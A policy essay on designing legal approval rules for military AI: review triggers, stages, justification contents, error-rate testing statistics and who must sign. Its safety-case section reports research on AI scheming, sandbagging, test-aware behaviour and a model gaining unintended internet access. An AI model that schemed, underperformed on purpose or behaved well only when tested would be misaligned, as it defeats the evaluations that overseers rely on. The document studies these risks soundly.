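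A rule could instead apply when tests find that a model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted frameworks that call for stronger security and deployment controls when a model crosses a capability threshold. Under these frameworks the company decides whether its model has crossed the threshold, though a law could give that decision to a government testing body. Capability tests measure danger more directly than compute does, but the results come after training, and testers may miss an ability that a user finds later. Both approaches also focus on the developer. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out, they leave largely open who downstream may obtain the capability. Downstream users include a defence department that buys a finished model.

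### Which stages need approval

Gillibrand's bill requires approval before "operational deployment", meaning use in a military mission or other "real-world military activity". Testing, training, evaluation and experimentation do not count if they take place in a controlled environment. A team could therefore build a targeting tool and test it on old footage without approval. It would need approval to try the tool in a live operation, even as a pilot, because a live operation is not a controlled environment.

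Coons and Reed's bill requires a review before "a decision to enter prototyping or formal development" and another before fielding. Officials can change a design more cheaply at the first review, but they have test results only at the second.

The Pentagon's existing directive requires the first review at formal development. Extending that review to prototyping makes more sense for missiles than for software, because two analysts can build a prototype on a commercial model in an afternoon. If every attempt needed an under secretary's review, they would either stop experimenting or avoid the review by calling their prototypes something else.

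An early review also achieves less when an agency buys its model. The developer has usually finished training the model before the agency considers it, so the review can cover only how the agency uses it. A legislature that wants to regulate training needs a rule that applies to developers, which is one reason licensing bills use compute thresholds.

Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* also distinguishes development from fielding, but only for waivers of its limits on lethal autonomous weapons. The secretary would have to notify Congress within five days of issuing a waiver for formal development, and again within five days of issuing one for fielding.

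Drafters who attach one condition to several stages risk making it impossible to meet at the earliest stage. Gillibrand's bill bans autonomous weapons but makes exceptions, such as for supervised systems that defend a base against incoming attacks. A system under one of these exceptions may be "developed, procured, fielded, or employed only if the Secretary certifies" that it has completed realistic testing. Read literally, this forbids developing a system until it has passed tests that can't be run until it has been developed. The sponsor presumably meant the certification to come before fielding, since another clause requires the secretary to send it to Congress 30 days before fielding. Giving each stage its own condition would fix the problem.

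### What reopens an approval

An approval is based on evidence about the system as it was when the official signed. Developers may replace a commercial model every few weeks, and the government wants to adopt new versions faster. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the president told the Pentagon in a June 2026 memorandum to revise its buying procedures for "the rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models". MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the House defence bill would create a framework for rapid deployment. Requiring a full review of every version would conflict with both the memorandum and the bill.

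Slotkin's bill has the clearest list of changes that matter. After a waiver, the secretary would have to notify Congress again if a modification made any of the following "substantially differ" from what the secretary had previously waived:

- the system's algorithms;
- its intended missions;
- the environments where the military intends to use it;
- its intended targets;
- the countermeasures expected from an adversary.

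Most of these concern how and where people use the weapon, which can change more than the software does. If an enemy learns to disguise its trucks, old test results may no longer apply. But the bill requires notice only when such a change comes from a modification to the system, so a new disguise would not trigger it. Congress also receives the notice only after the change has happened, and the secretary does not have to make a new decision.

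"Algorithms" is the weakest item on the list. A new version of a language model may run on much the same code with different weights (the numbers learned in training), so an agency could claim that the algorithm had not changed. The section of Gillibrand's bill on security incidents is more specific. It requires companies to report unauthorised alteration of fine-tuning data, saved versions of a model, the documents the model searches, its standing instructions and its safety filters, among other things. A drafter could use the same list for authorised changes. As the bill stands, a company would have to report an intruder who rewrote the model's standing instructions, but the approving official would not have to review the system again if the company rewrote them itself.

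Nothing in the bill's approval section makes an approval expire or requires a new one. The section requires monitoring after deployment but sets no consequences for what the monitoring finds. Companies must also report newly discovered dangerous capabilities within seven days. Such a report would be a natural reason to reopen an approval, but the bill does not link the two. The only permission that expires is for otherwise banned autonomous weapons that Congress has specifically authorised. It lasts three years, and to renew it the secretary must certify that the weapon stayed within its approved limits.

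Under Coons and Reed's bill, each verification lasts three years. The department must then review the system again, and a fielded system goes through the pre-fielding review "as if it had not been deployed". A "substantially similar variant" of a verified system also counts as verified. The bill doesn't define "substantially similar" or specify who decides, so a model that its developer updates every six weeks might need none of the 26 reviews that its updates would otherwise require over three years.

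Whether an update needs review can depend on which earlier version officials compare it with. Suppose they approve a tool that is wrong 4% of the time, and treat a new version as similar if its error rate is no more than half a percentage point higher. If they compare each version with the one before it, eight updates could take the error rate to 8% without a review. Comparing each version with the approved one would instead send anything above 4.5% back for review. The bill's wording seems to favour comparison with the approved version, but an explicit rule would be safer.

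The bill requires further testing after changes, to check that "critical safety features have not been degraded", but it does not state that a failed test suspends the verification.

For models that change often, the most workable approach is probably to approve a use together with measured limits. The official would sign for a particular mission, place and type of target, and for the highest error rates the agency may accept. Engineers would run the same tests on every new version before switching to it, and a version would need a new approval only if it exceeded the limits. The agency would need a contract that lets it keep the old version until the tests finish. It would also need separate limits for different regions and types of target, because the average error rate can stay steady while errors become concentrated in one place. Tests can still miss a new kind of failure, so the approval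 should expire after a fixed period even if every version passes.

### One targeting tool under each trigger

Suppose a military intelligence unit connects a commercial language model to drone reports and intercepted messages. Training the model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Forty analysts use the tool, which recommends 100 vehicles a day as targets for air strikes, and an officer decides on each strike. Six months later the developer supplies a new version of the model that is equally accurate but much faster, and the tool starts to recommend 300 vehicles a day.

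| Trigger | Before the first use | When the new version arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm (Deeks) | The president signs an AI Determination, because a wrong recommendation could kill | The agency informs Congress if it judges that the tool's use has changed significantly |
| Listed uses (Gillibrand's bill) | An official at under secretary level or above approves it in writing | Nobody has to approve it again |
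| Risk levels (Coons and Reed's bill) | The department reviews it, unless an exception applies | The department tests the change but repeats the review only if the version is not "substantially similar" |
| Number of users (the 2026 defence act) | The tool is not "major", because it has 40 users | No change |
| Training compute | The model is above a threshold of 10²⁵ and below one of 10²⁶ | No change, unless the new version took far more training |
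| Measured capability | The rule applies if tests find a listed danger, such as skill at cyber attacks | The rule applies if the new version crosses the threshold |

Slotkin's waiver rule would not apply at all, because an officer decides on every strike.

The exception in the Coons-Reed row is serious because its wording, "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", could easily describe a program that ranks targets automatically and hands the list to an officer. Such a program would be exempt from both reviews and from the testing duties. A lawyer could argue the opposite, since the bill introduces its exceptions as categories of autonomous weapon systems, and a system that is not a weapon cannot belong to one. The Senate committee took most of its draft from this bill, so anyone who uses that draft as a model should check whether it kept the exception. Adding a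 sentence that says the exception does not cover AI that recommends targets would settle the question.

The new version could do harm even though it is no less accurate. If 2% of its recommendations are wrong, the officers now receive six wrong ones a day instead of two, and have a third of the time to consider each recommendation. None of the bills lists output volume among the changes that reopen an approval. A drafter could add it, or make the approving official set a daily maximum.

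The unit could also change the tool's use without any update, by asking it to recommend individual people instead of vehicles. Under Deeks's proposal, this would probably be a significant change that the agency had to report. Under Gillibrand's bill, both uses are "target recommendation", so the original approval would seem to remain valid. But the department must document the intended targets before the official approves the tool. If the bill limited each approval to the documented targets, missions and environments, the unit would need a new signature before asking the tool to recommend people.

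## Writing the justification

Once a law specifies which systems need approval, the drafter has to decide what the approval document must contain. A useful test is whether a reader could disagree with the document. A statement that a system "will enhance operational effectiveness" fails this test because it is too vague to dispute.

### What a reader needs in order to disagree

Suppose an army wants a drone that finds and attacks enemy radar trucks without an operator confirming each target. A sceptical reader would need to know:

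- the purpose, in terms that someone can check, such as destroying radars that drive away sooner than a crew can confirm the target;
- the alternatives that the army rejected, such as jamming the radars or keeping an operator in contact by satellite, and why it rejected them;
- the evidence that the drone works, including who ran the tests and where;
- the ways in which it is known to fail, such as mistaking a fire engine's raised ladder for a radar mast;
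- the legal basis for using it;
- the limits on its use, including the area, the dates and the permitted targets;
- how to stop it, including who may give the order and what the drone does if it loses contact.

Two of the 2026 Senate bills list required contents. Gillibrand's bill lists what the Pentagon must complete before an official approves a high-consequence application, and Slotkin's lists what Congress must receive when the defence secretary waives the limits on an autonomous weapon.

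| What the reader needs | Gillibrand's bill | Slotkin's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended missions | The rationale for the waiver |
| Rejected alternatives | Nothing | Nothing |
| Evidence | Realistic testing, in adversarial conditions where feasible | Performance assessments and test results |
| Known failures | Limitations, failure modes and assumptions | Measures to reduce unintended attacks, but not the failures themselves |
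| Legal basis | A legal and policy review | Nothing |
| Limits on use | Intended environments, and intended targets or decisions | The period and area of use, and the length of the waiver |
| How to stop it | Procedures for override and shutdown, and a fallback if the system fails | Procedures for activation and deactivation |

The table covers five of Gillibrand's eight minimum requirements. The other three are record-keeping, monitoring after deployment, and suitable training and doctrine.

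Rejected alternatives are missing from both bills, from covert action findings, and from Deeks's AI Determination. This is a serious gap because a finding and a Determination must each state that something is necessary, and a reader can't judge that without knowing what else might have worked.

Under Gillibrand's requirements, the department assembles a file. The official's document could be a single sentence, since the official only has to determine in writing that the application meets the requirements. The notice to the armed services committees is more detailed. It summarises the testing and names the accountable decision-makers and operators, but omits the legal review and the reason the department wants the system.

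The eight requirements also apply only "as appropriate to the application". Some flexibility makes sense, because a translation tool doesn't need the same tests as a missile. But an official could judge a requirement inappropriate without telling anyone. The bill could require a written reason for each omission.

### Completing the tests and passing them

A procedural standard requires an agency to carry out certain steps, while a substantive standard requires the system, or the decision to use it, to be good enough.

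Gillibrand's approval rule is mostly procedural. It requires testing "sufficient to assess" a system's performance, but sets no minimum for that performance. If a targeting tool is wrong in 30 of 100 realistic trials, the department has still met the testing requirement. The official could refuse to approve the tool, and probably would, but the bill doesn't require a refusal.

Procedural standards have advantages. An auditor can check whether a test took place, and a legislature doesn't have to choose one acceptable error rate for hundreds of different systems. These standards also produce the evidence needed for any later argument.

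Deeks's requirement that the benefits outweigh the risks is substantive, but it would be hard to show that a president had weighed them wrongly. The benefits might be military and the risks diplomatic, and there is no common unit for comparing them. A numerical standard is easier to enforce. An official who sets a maximum error rate for a system should explain in the justification why that rate is acceptable, and should choose it before testing begins, because an official who has seen the results can always pick a rate that the system has met.

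### As few errors as a trained operator

Slotkin's bill would let the secretary waive the limits on an autonomous weapon only after certifying that the weapon's probability of producing "a result inconsistent with commander intent" is no higher than the documented error rate of trained operators doing the same job in the same conditions.

Suppose trained crews attack the wrong target 1% of the time. If the drone's true error rate is p, its chance of completing n independent trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that its rate is below 1%, testers need enough clean trials that a drone with a 1% rate would have at most a 5% chance of doing as well:

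0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The drone therefore has to complete 299 trials without error. If crews are wrong only 0.1% of the time, it has to complete 2,995.

The bill sets no confidence level, so a secretary might certify the drone after 50 trials without an error. A drone with an error rate of 5.8%, nearly six times the crews' rate, would get through 50 trials without an error about one time in twenty.

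Drones can make some errors and still pass, but the test has to be longer.

| Errors in the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |
| 5 | 1,049 | about 10,510 |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 299 trials, extend to 473 after one error and to 628 after a second, a drone with an error rate of exactly 1% will pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

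Short tests also fail good systems. A drone that makes half as many errors as the crews has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without an error. It has a 57% chance of passing the 1,049-trial version, which allows up to five errors. An agency that wants to field good weapons therefore has its own reason to pay for longer tests.

The crews' error rate is uncertain too. If they made 10 errors in 1,000 recorded trials, the observed rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If they made 2 errors in 200 trials, the observed rate is the same, but the interval is wider, from about 0.1% to 3.6%. A cautious tester who wanted to show that the drone's error rate is below the lower end of the interval would need about 620 trials without an error in the first case and 2,500 in the second.

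A better approach would be to put crews and drones through similar trials and compare the results directly. If the crews made 10 errors in 1,000 trials, a standard statistical test would show at the 95% level that the drone was more accurate only if it made three or fewer in its own 1,000. This standard is demanding, because a drone exactly as accurate as the crews would fail at least 95% of the time, however many trials were run. A legislature that found this too strict could let the drone's error rate exceed the crews' by a small stated margin.

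Extra trials don't help if the test conditions differ from those of real missions. Suppose the drone errs 0.5% of the time in open desert and 4% of the time in towns. If testers run 90% of the trials in the desert, its average error rate in testing is 0.85%, which is below the crews' 1%. If the army then flies half its missions over towns, the rate rises to 2.25%. Testers should therefore report results separately for each kind of place and target. They also need to vary the trials, because 299 passes over the same ten trucks give much less information than 299 different encounters.

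The bill also describes errors in two ways. The certification covers only results inconsistent with the commander's intent, while the test results sent to Congress must also cover misidentified targets and unintended actions. If the drone mistakes a bus for a radar truck but runs low on fuel before attacking, it has misidentified a target, yet a lawyer could argue that the result was consistent with the commander's intent. Using the longer description in both places would fix this. Testers would also need the commander's intent in writing before each trial, or they could decide afterwards that a surprising result had been acceptable.

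Comparing a weapon with people makes the standard weakest where people perform worst. If crews are wrong 10% of the time at night, 29 trials without an error are enough to show that the drone does better, even though it might still hit the wrong target in nearly one attack in ten. Adding a fixed maximum error rate to the comparison would prevent this. For some jobs, such as intercepting dozens of missiles at once, there may be no documented human error rate, and the bill contains no instructions for the secretary in that case.

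### Safety cases

An error rate is only one part of a justification. A safety case is a fuller document that must explain why the evidence supports the conclusion that a system is safe enough. Anthropic has adopted the UK AI Safety Institute's definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

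For the drone, the claim might be that during a particular operation it will attack the wrong target no more often than a crew would. The argument might be that this can happen in only two ways, by the drone misidentifying a vehicle or leaving its permitted area, and that both are rare enough. The evidence would be the trial results and an inspection of the drone's navigation system. A reviewer then looks for reasons to doubt the claim (specialists call these defeaters). One might be that every truck in the trials was the same model. The army would have to answer it with more evidence, narrow the claim, or explain why it accepts the remaining risk.

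*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers could use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In its sketches of such arguments, Anthropic aimed, ideally, to set an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe, and it expected that a complete case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

A detailed outside review of one such case is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend, which researchers call scheming. The argument had two steps:

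1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model needs both situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances, and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
2. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked one or the other.

The reviewers challenged the first step by citing accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. If careless changes can get past ordinary controls, a deliberate one might too. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

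They also found the tests too weak for the second step. The results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. DeepMind also had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

More basically, DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" in the safety case or specified whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or across all of Google. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. A statute could easily address these problems by requiring the document to define its terms and name the decision it supports.

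Barrett and colleagues still thought the case was unusually explicit by industry standards, and attributed its gaps to the field's immaturity. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) likewise found in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for frontier AI had significant limitations by the standards of established safety engineering practice.

The DeepMind review also gives a reason to doubt comparisons between AI and human error rates. DeepMind had compared oversight of its model with oversight of employees, and the reviewers replied that AI systems act faster, at greater scale and with more correlated mistakes. For example, a hundred crews with a 1% error rate will tend to make different mistakes on different days, while a hundred copies of the same drone may all attack the same kind of bus on the same morning.

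### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" but did not require a full one for every run. It acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

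According to Bu Shuqing in the Chinese-language *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), the guidelines require the document to cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the developer contains and monitors the model. Developers should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. This matters for any error-rate standard, because thousands of clean trials would prove little about a model that behaved well only during tests.

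Someone from outside the training team must then write a dissent, looking for weaknesses in the safety argument and independently assessing the risk. The training team has to reply before the document goes to senior leaders for approval. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the argument, the company must start its plan for pausing the affected runs. Few AI approval rules are this clear about what evidence would reopen a decision.

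The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), thought full adoption would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. But he did not believe that following every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he was wary of relying on lists of risks. Safeguards based on a list can miss risks that the company did not think of.

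Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (2026) that OpenAI resumed frontier reinforcement learning on 1 October, after adding safeguards. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety groups, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Under the guidelines, this kind of discovery is a possible reason to pause.

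By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and from there to the public. Two days earlier it had signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement the safety cases. As Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), one of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims:

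- that training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards;
- that strong tests do not provoke them into subversion;
- that they have not attempted it during internal use;
- that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

These are good models for a drafter, because a single clear counterexample would disprove most of them.

OpenAI has since proposed that developers should have to show adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). That would be a substantive standard, but the proposal leaves open who would enforce it.

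### Boilerplate

An agency can meet almost any legal requirement for what a justification must contain by copying the last approval and changing the name of the system, but the official who signs the document then learns nothing from it. Barrett and colleagues similarly warn that safety cases help people understand risks only if an organisation doesn't treat them as "a compliance deliverable".

Their recommendations include several ways to make copying harder. Reviewers should ask the authors which parts of the argument are weakest, how long the case remains valid and what would invalidate it. Reviewers should also list the risks themselves before reading the authors' list, so that it doesn't limit what they look for. OpenAI's written dissent has a related purpose. A statute could also require justifications to name the rejected alternatives and to state limits as numbers, since a figure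 copied from another system will often be visibly wrong.

All of these could become routine as well. A colleague who knows that the project will go ahead anyway may write a dissent as empty as the document it criticises. The risk is smaller if the dissenter works outside the project's chain of command and the legislature receives both the dissent and the reply.

There is little evidence that any of these measures improves what agencies write. The DeepMind review shows that outsiders can find serious flaws in a carefully written, published justification, but not that authors write better ones because they expect a review. DeepMind had also chosen to publish its case, which an agency with something to hide would not do.

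Good reviews also take time. Six people spent about a day a week for three months on the DeepMind case, or roughly four months of one person's full-time work, and completed only one round of criticism. If the Pentagon had thirty systems that needed approval, reviewing them this thoroughly would take ten people working full-time for a year. The department could afford that, though reviewers would also need the right skills and, often, security clearances. It could probably train its own reviewers, since some of the six had never worked on a safety case.

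## Choosing who must sign

Even a good justification protects nobody unless the person who reads it can refuse to sign. A drafter has to decide how senior that person should be, how many people must agree, whether they may delegate, and whether any of them should come from outside the programme requesting the system.

The main American proposals would each require one signature, though they differ on the signatory's seniority and on delegation. The Pentagon's existing rule for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires three signatures.

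| Rule | Who signs | Signatures | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeks's AI Determination | The president | One | Cabinet members could sign instead if there were too many |
| Slotkin's bill | The defence secretary, when waiving the limits on autonomous weapons | One | Barred |
| Gillibrand's bill | An official whom the secretary designates | One | No lower than an under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
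| Coons and Reed's bill | The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who must consult the vice chairman before fielding | One | Not addressed |
| Directive 3000.09 | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | Three before development, three before fielding | Not addressed |

Under secretaries rank just below the defence secretary and the deputy secretary. The vice chairman is the second most senior officer in the US military.

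### Seniority and delegation

A senior signatory can turn down a system that powerful people want. A programme manager might lose their job for blocking a general's favourite project, but a defence secretary could block it safely. Senior officials also answer for a wider range of consequences. Of the signatories in the table, only the president is responsible for diplomacy as well as defence.

The more senior the signatory, the less time they have to read each file. At four hours a file, reading about the thirty systems in the earlier example would take 120 hours, or three working weeks. An under secretary could find that time, but a president probably could not. It therefore makes sense to match the signatory's rank to the widest harm a system could do. The president should sign for a tool that could start a war, while an under secretary could sign for one whose failures would stay within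 a single operation. Slotkin's choice of the secretary is reasonable for waivers because they set aside a ban and should be rare.

Naming a senior official in a statute doesn't guarantee that the official will decide personally. Unless a statute forbids it, US law generally lets a president delegate statutory functions to Senate-confirmed officials, and lets a defence secretary act through others in the department. A drafter who wants a personal decision must require one explicitly, as Slotkin did. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also imposes a personal duty. It requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows exceptions of up to a year. Agency heads must report each exception in writing, "without designee". The administration evidently considers a personal duty workable, at least for something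 it wants to discourage.

Gillibrand's bill has a different weakness. It sets a minimum rank but lets the secretary choose the official, and the department has several under secretaries, including one for intelligence. If intelligence analysts wanted a targeting tool, the secretary could designate that under secretary to approve it. The secretary could also wait to see which officials favoured a system before designating one. The bill could prevent both by requiring the secretary to name an approving official for each category in advance, and by excluding anyone whose office requested, funded or developed the system.

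### The Pentagon's senior review

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The 2012 version required approval from the chairman instead of the vice chairman.

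The reviewers have to verify a list of points at each stage.

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Demonstrations have shown that they can do so, and can use the weapon lawfully |
| Limits | The weapon will keep to the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator | No separate check |
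| Failures | The design minimises failures and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets | Safety and security measures are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions, and have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate and operators can readily understand the controls |
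| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |
| AI principles | Plans exist for following the department's AI ethics principles | The weapon's use of AI will follow them |

The second review mostly asks for proof of things that the first accepted as plans.

Many systems never reach the reviewers. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets that an operator has selected;
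- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only objects as targets;
- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, on the same two conditions;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against objects.

None of the directive applies to cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines or "systems that are not weapon systems". The last exception, like the matching one in Coons and Reed's bill, probably leaves out a program that recommends targets to an officer. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would close a large gap but also send the reviewers many more files.

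The directive handles exemptions carefully in one respect. The acquisition under secretary must ensure that department guidance requires staff to document each decision that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. An auditor can then look for exempted weapons that should have been reviewed, which would be much harder if officials recorded only the cases they sent for review.

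The signatories are less independent of one another than their titles suggest, because the same working group supports all of them. Its members come from the policy, research, acquisition, testing, legal and AI offices and the Joint Staff. Breaking Defense quotes Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official at the time of the 2023 update, as saying that the group would "put the paper package together" for the senior reviewers, so all three signatories presumably read much the same package. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees weapons testing, has a representative in the group but does not sign.

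Any of the four officials may also ask the deputy secretary to waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". An official who expects a colleague to refuse can therefore try to avoid the refusal by requesting a waiver.

Coons and Reed's bill would turn much of this checklist into law but drop the signatures. The research under secretary alone would verify a system before prototyping. Before fielding, the same under secretary would have to consult the vice chairman but could proceed despite an objection. The policy and acquisition under secretaries would have no required role.

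The bill only sets a minimum, so the Pentagon could keep requiring three signatures, but a later secretary could reduce them to one without breaking the statute. The research under secretary is also an awkward choice to sign alone, because the directive has that official oversee research priorities for autonomy in weapons. The under secretary would often be judging work that the same office had promoted. A legislature that wants to preserve the present review should copy the list of signatories as well as the checklist.

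### What is known about its use

A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019, when the directive was about seven years old, that no weapon had yet "been required to undergo the Senior Review" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). In October 2023 an official told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular system, and did not explain why (Vincent, 2023). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), senior officials had not publicly confirmed by March 2026 whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Outsiders therefore can't count the approvals or tell whether the three signatories have ever rejected a weapon.

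The lack of reviews before 2019 has some innocent explanations. Review begins only when a weapon enters formal development, and in 2023 Breaking Defense described even the most advanced autonomous programmes, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, as still experimental. The exemptions also exclude many defensive weapons from review.

The requirement may have discouraged some proposals too. In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls that many people inside the department believed it banned autonomous weapons. The official argues that fear of bureaucracy was holding back development, even though the reviews use "a simple checklist, based on rules that already exist". Having worked on the policy, the official has a reason to describe it as light. But if the account is right, officials were avoiding a review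 they had never been through, and a statute with a clearer scope might offer more protection while discouraging fewer proposals.

At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, pointed out that the Pentagon wanted $55 billion for its autonomous warfare group in the next fiscal year, up from $225 million. She said the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the research under secretary, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating", according to Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). Coons and Reed would require only his signature.

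Michael's reasons included the abilities of adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran. The Cipher Brief reports that he wanted policy to reflect "different risk levels" and expected it to change more often than in the past. One of his examples was a space-based interceptor that might hit a missile in the first 90 seconds after launch. Senior reviewers approve such a weapon long before anyone fires it; they don't approve each shot, which no committee could do in that time. A weapon's speed is therefore a poor reason for having fewer signatories.

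On 5 June the president ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In late July Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, was still discussing what an update should contain, amid disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. No revised text appears to have become public by early December. The defence committees may see one before the public does, because the secretary must tell them of any change within 30 days.

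The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 is the best guide to current practice until a new version appears. But a bill should not define its signatories as "the officials listed in Directive 3000.09", because the Pentagon could then change who must sign by reissuing the directive.

### What a second signature adds

An extra signatory may notice a flaw that the others missed. How much this helps depends on whether they look at different evidence.

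Suppose a weapon has a serious flaw, and each reviewer has a 20% chance of missing it. If three reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Now suppose all three rely on one test report, which has a 10% chance of failing to reveal the flaw. If the report is wrong, nobody can catch the problem. If it is right, each reviewer still has a 20% chance of missing it. The chance that the flaw gets through becomes

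0.1 + (0.9 × 0.008) = 0.1072, or about 10.7%

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published real miss rates for such reviews. They do show how quickly extra reviewers stop helping.

| Reviewers | Flaw gets through if they work independently | Flaw gets through if they share one report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.03% |

When reviewers share one report, adding signatures cannot reduce the chance of letting the flaw through below 10%. But if a separate team runs a second test that also has a 10% chance of missing the flaw, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first team's, both reports will miss it only 1% of the time. Three reviewers who read both would let the flaw through about 1.8% of the time.

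The Pentagon's review looks closer to the right-hand column, because one working group prepares the file. Real reviewers may also have similar training, face the same deadline and work for the same secretary, which the numbers don't account for. The drafter can counter this by giving signatories different questions to answer and a right to commission their own tests.

### Two systems outside AI

British surveillance law requires a second signatory whom the first cannot overrule. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency that wants to intercept someone's communications normally needs a warrant from a secretary of state, who must personally decide that the interception is necessary and proportionate. If the minister can't sign the warrant, a senior official may sign it, but only with the minister's express authorisation. A judicial commissioner, a current or former senior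 judge, must then approve the decision before the warrant takes effect.

The commissioner reviews the minister's reasoning by the standards that courts apply to government decisions, rather than making the whole decision afresh. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the head commissioner to reconsider but cannot override the refusal. In an urgent case, the minister may issue the warrant first. A commissioner must then decide within three working days whether to approve it, and the warrant ends if the commissioner refuses.

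This arrangement gives the second signatory a different job and no stake in getting the intelligence. It doesn't fully solve the problem of shared evidence, because both signatories depend heavily on what the agency tells them. A judge also has no special skill in deciding whether a drone has completed enough trials. For AI weapons, an independent tester would be a better second signatory.

A judge makes more sense for AI surveillance. The United States already uses one for some domestic intelligence surveillance, where the attorney general approves an application and a special court issues the order. Gillibrand's bill would let a single defence official approve AI that tracks individual Americans. Coons and Reed's bill would ban using AI to monitor people in the United States without a warrant, but it exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". A lawyer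 could read that exemption so broadly that little of the ban remained. Giving a judge a veto over weapons would be harder, because a president could object that it interfered with command of the armed forces.

American rules for launching nuclear material into space set the signatory's seniority more systematically. A presidential memorandum of 2019 set three tiers for spacecraft that carry such material. For government launches, the head of the sponsoring agency, such as NASA, authorises the lower two tiers and the president authorises the highest. A launch belongs in the highest tier if the safety analysis finds at least a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that would expose any member of the public to more than 25 rem of radiation, five times the yearly limit for American radiation workers. The president must also authorise launches of reactors that use highly enriched uranium, because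 such fuel could help someone make a bomb. For the upper two tiers, a board with members from several agencies reviews the safety analysis.

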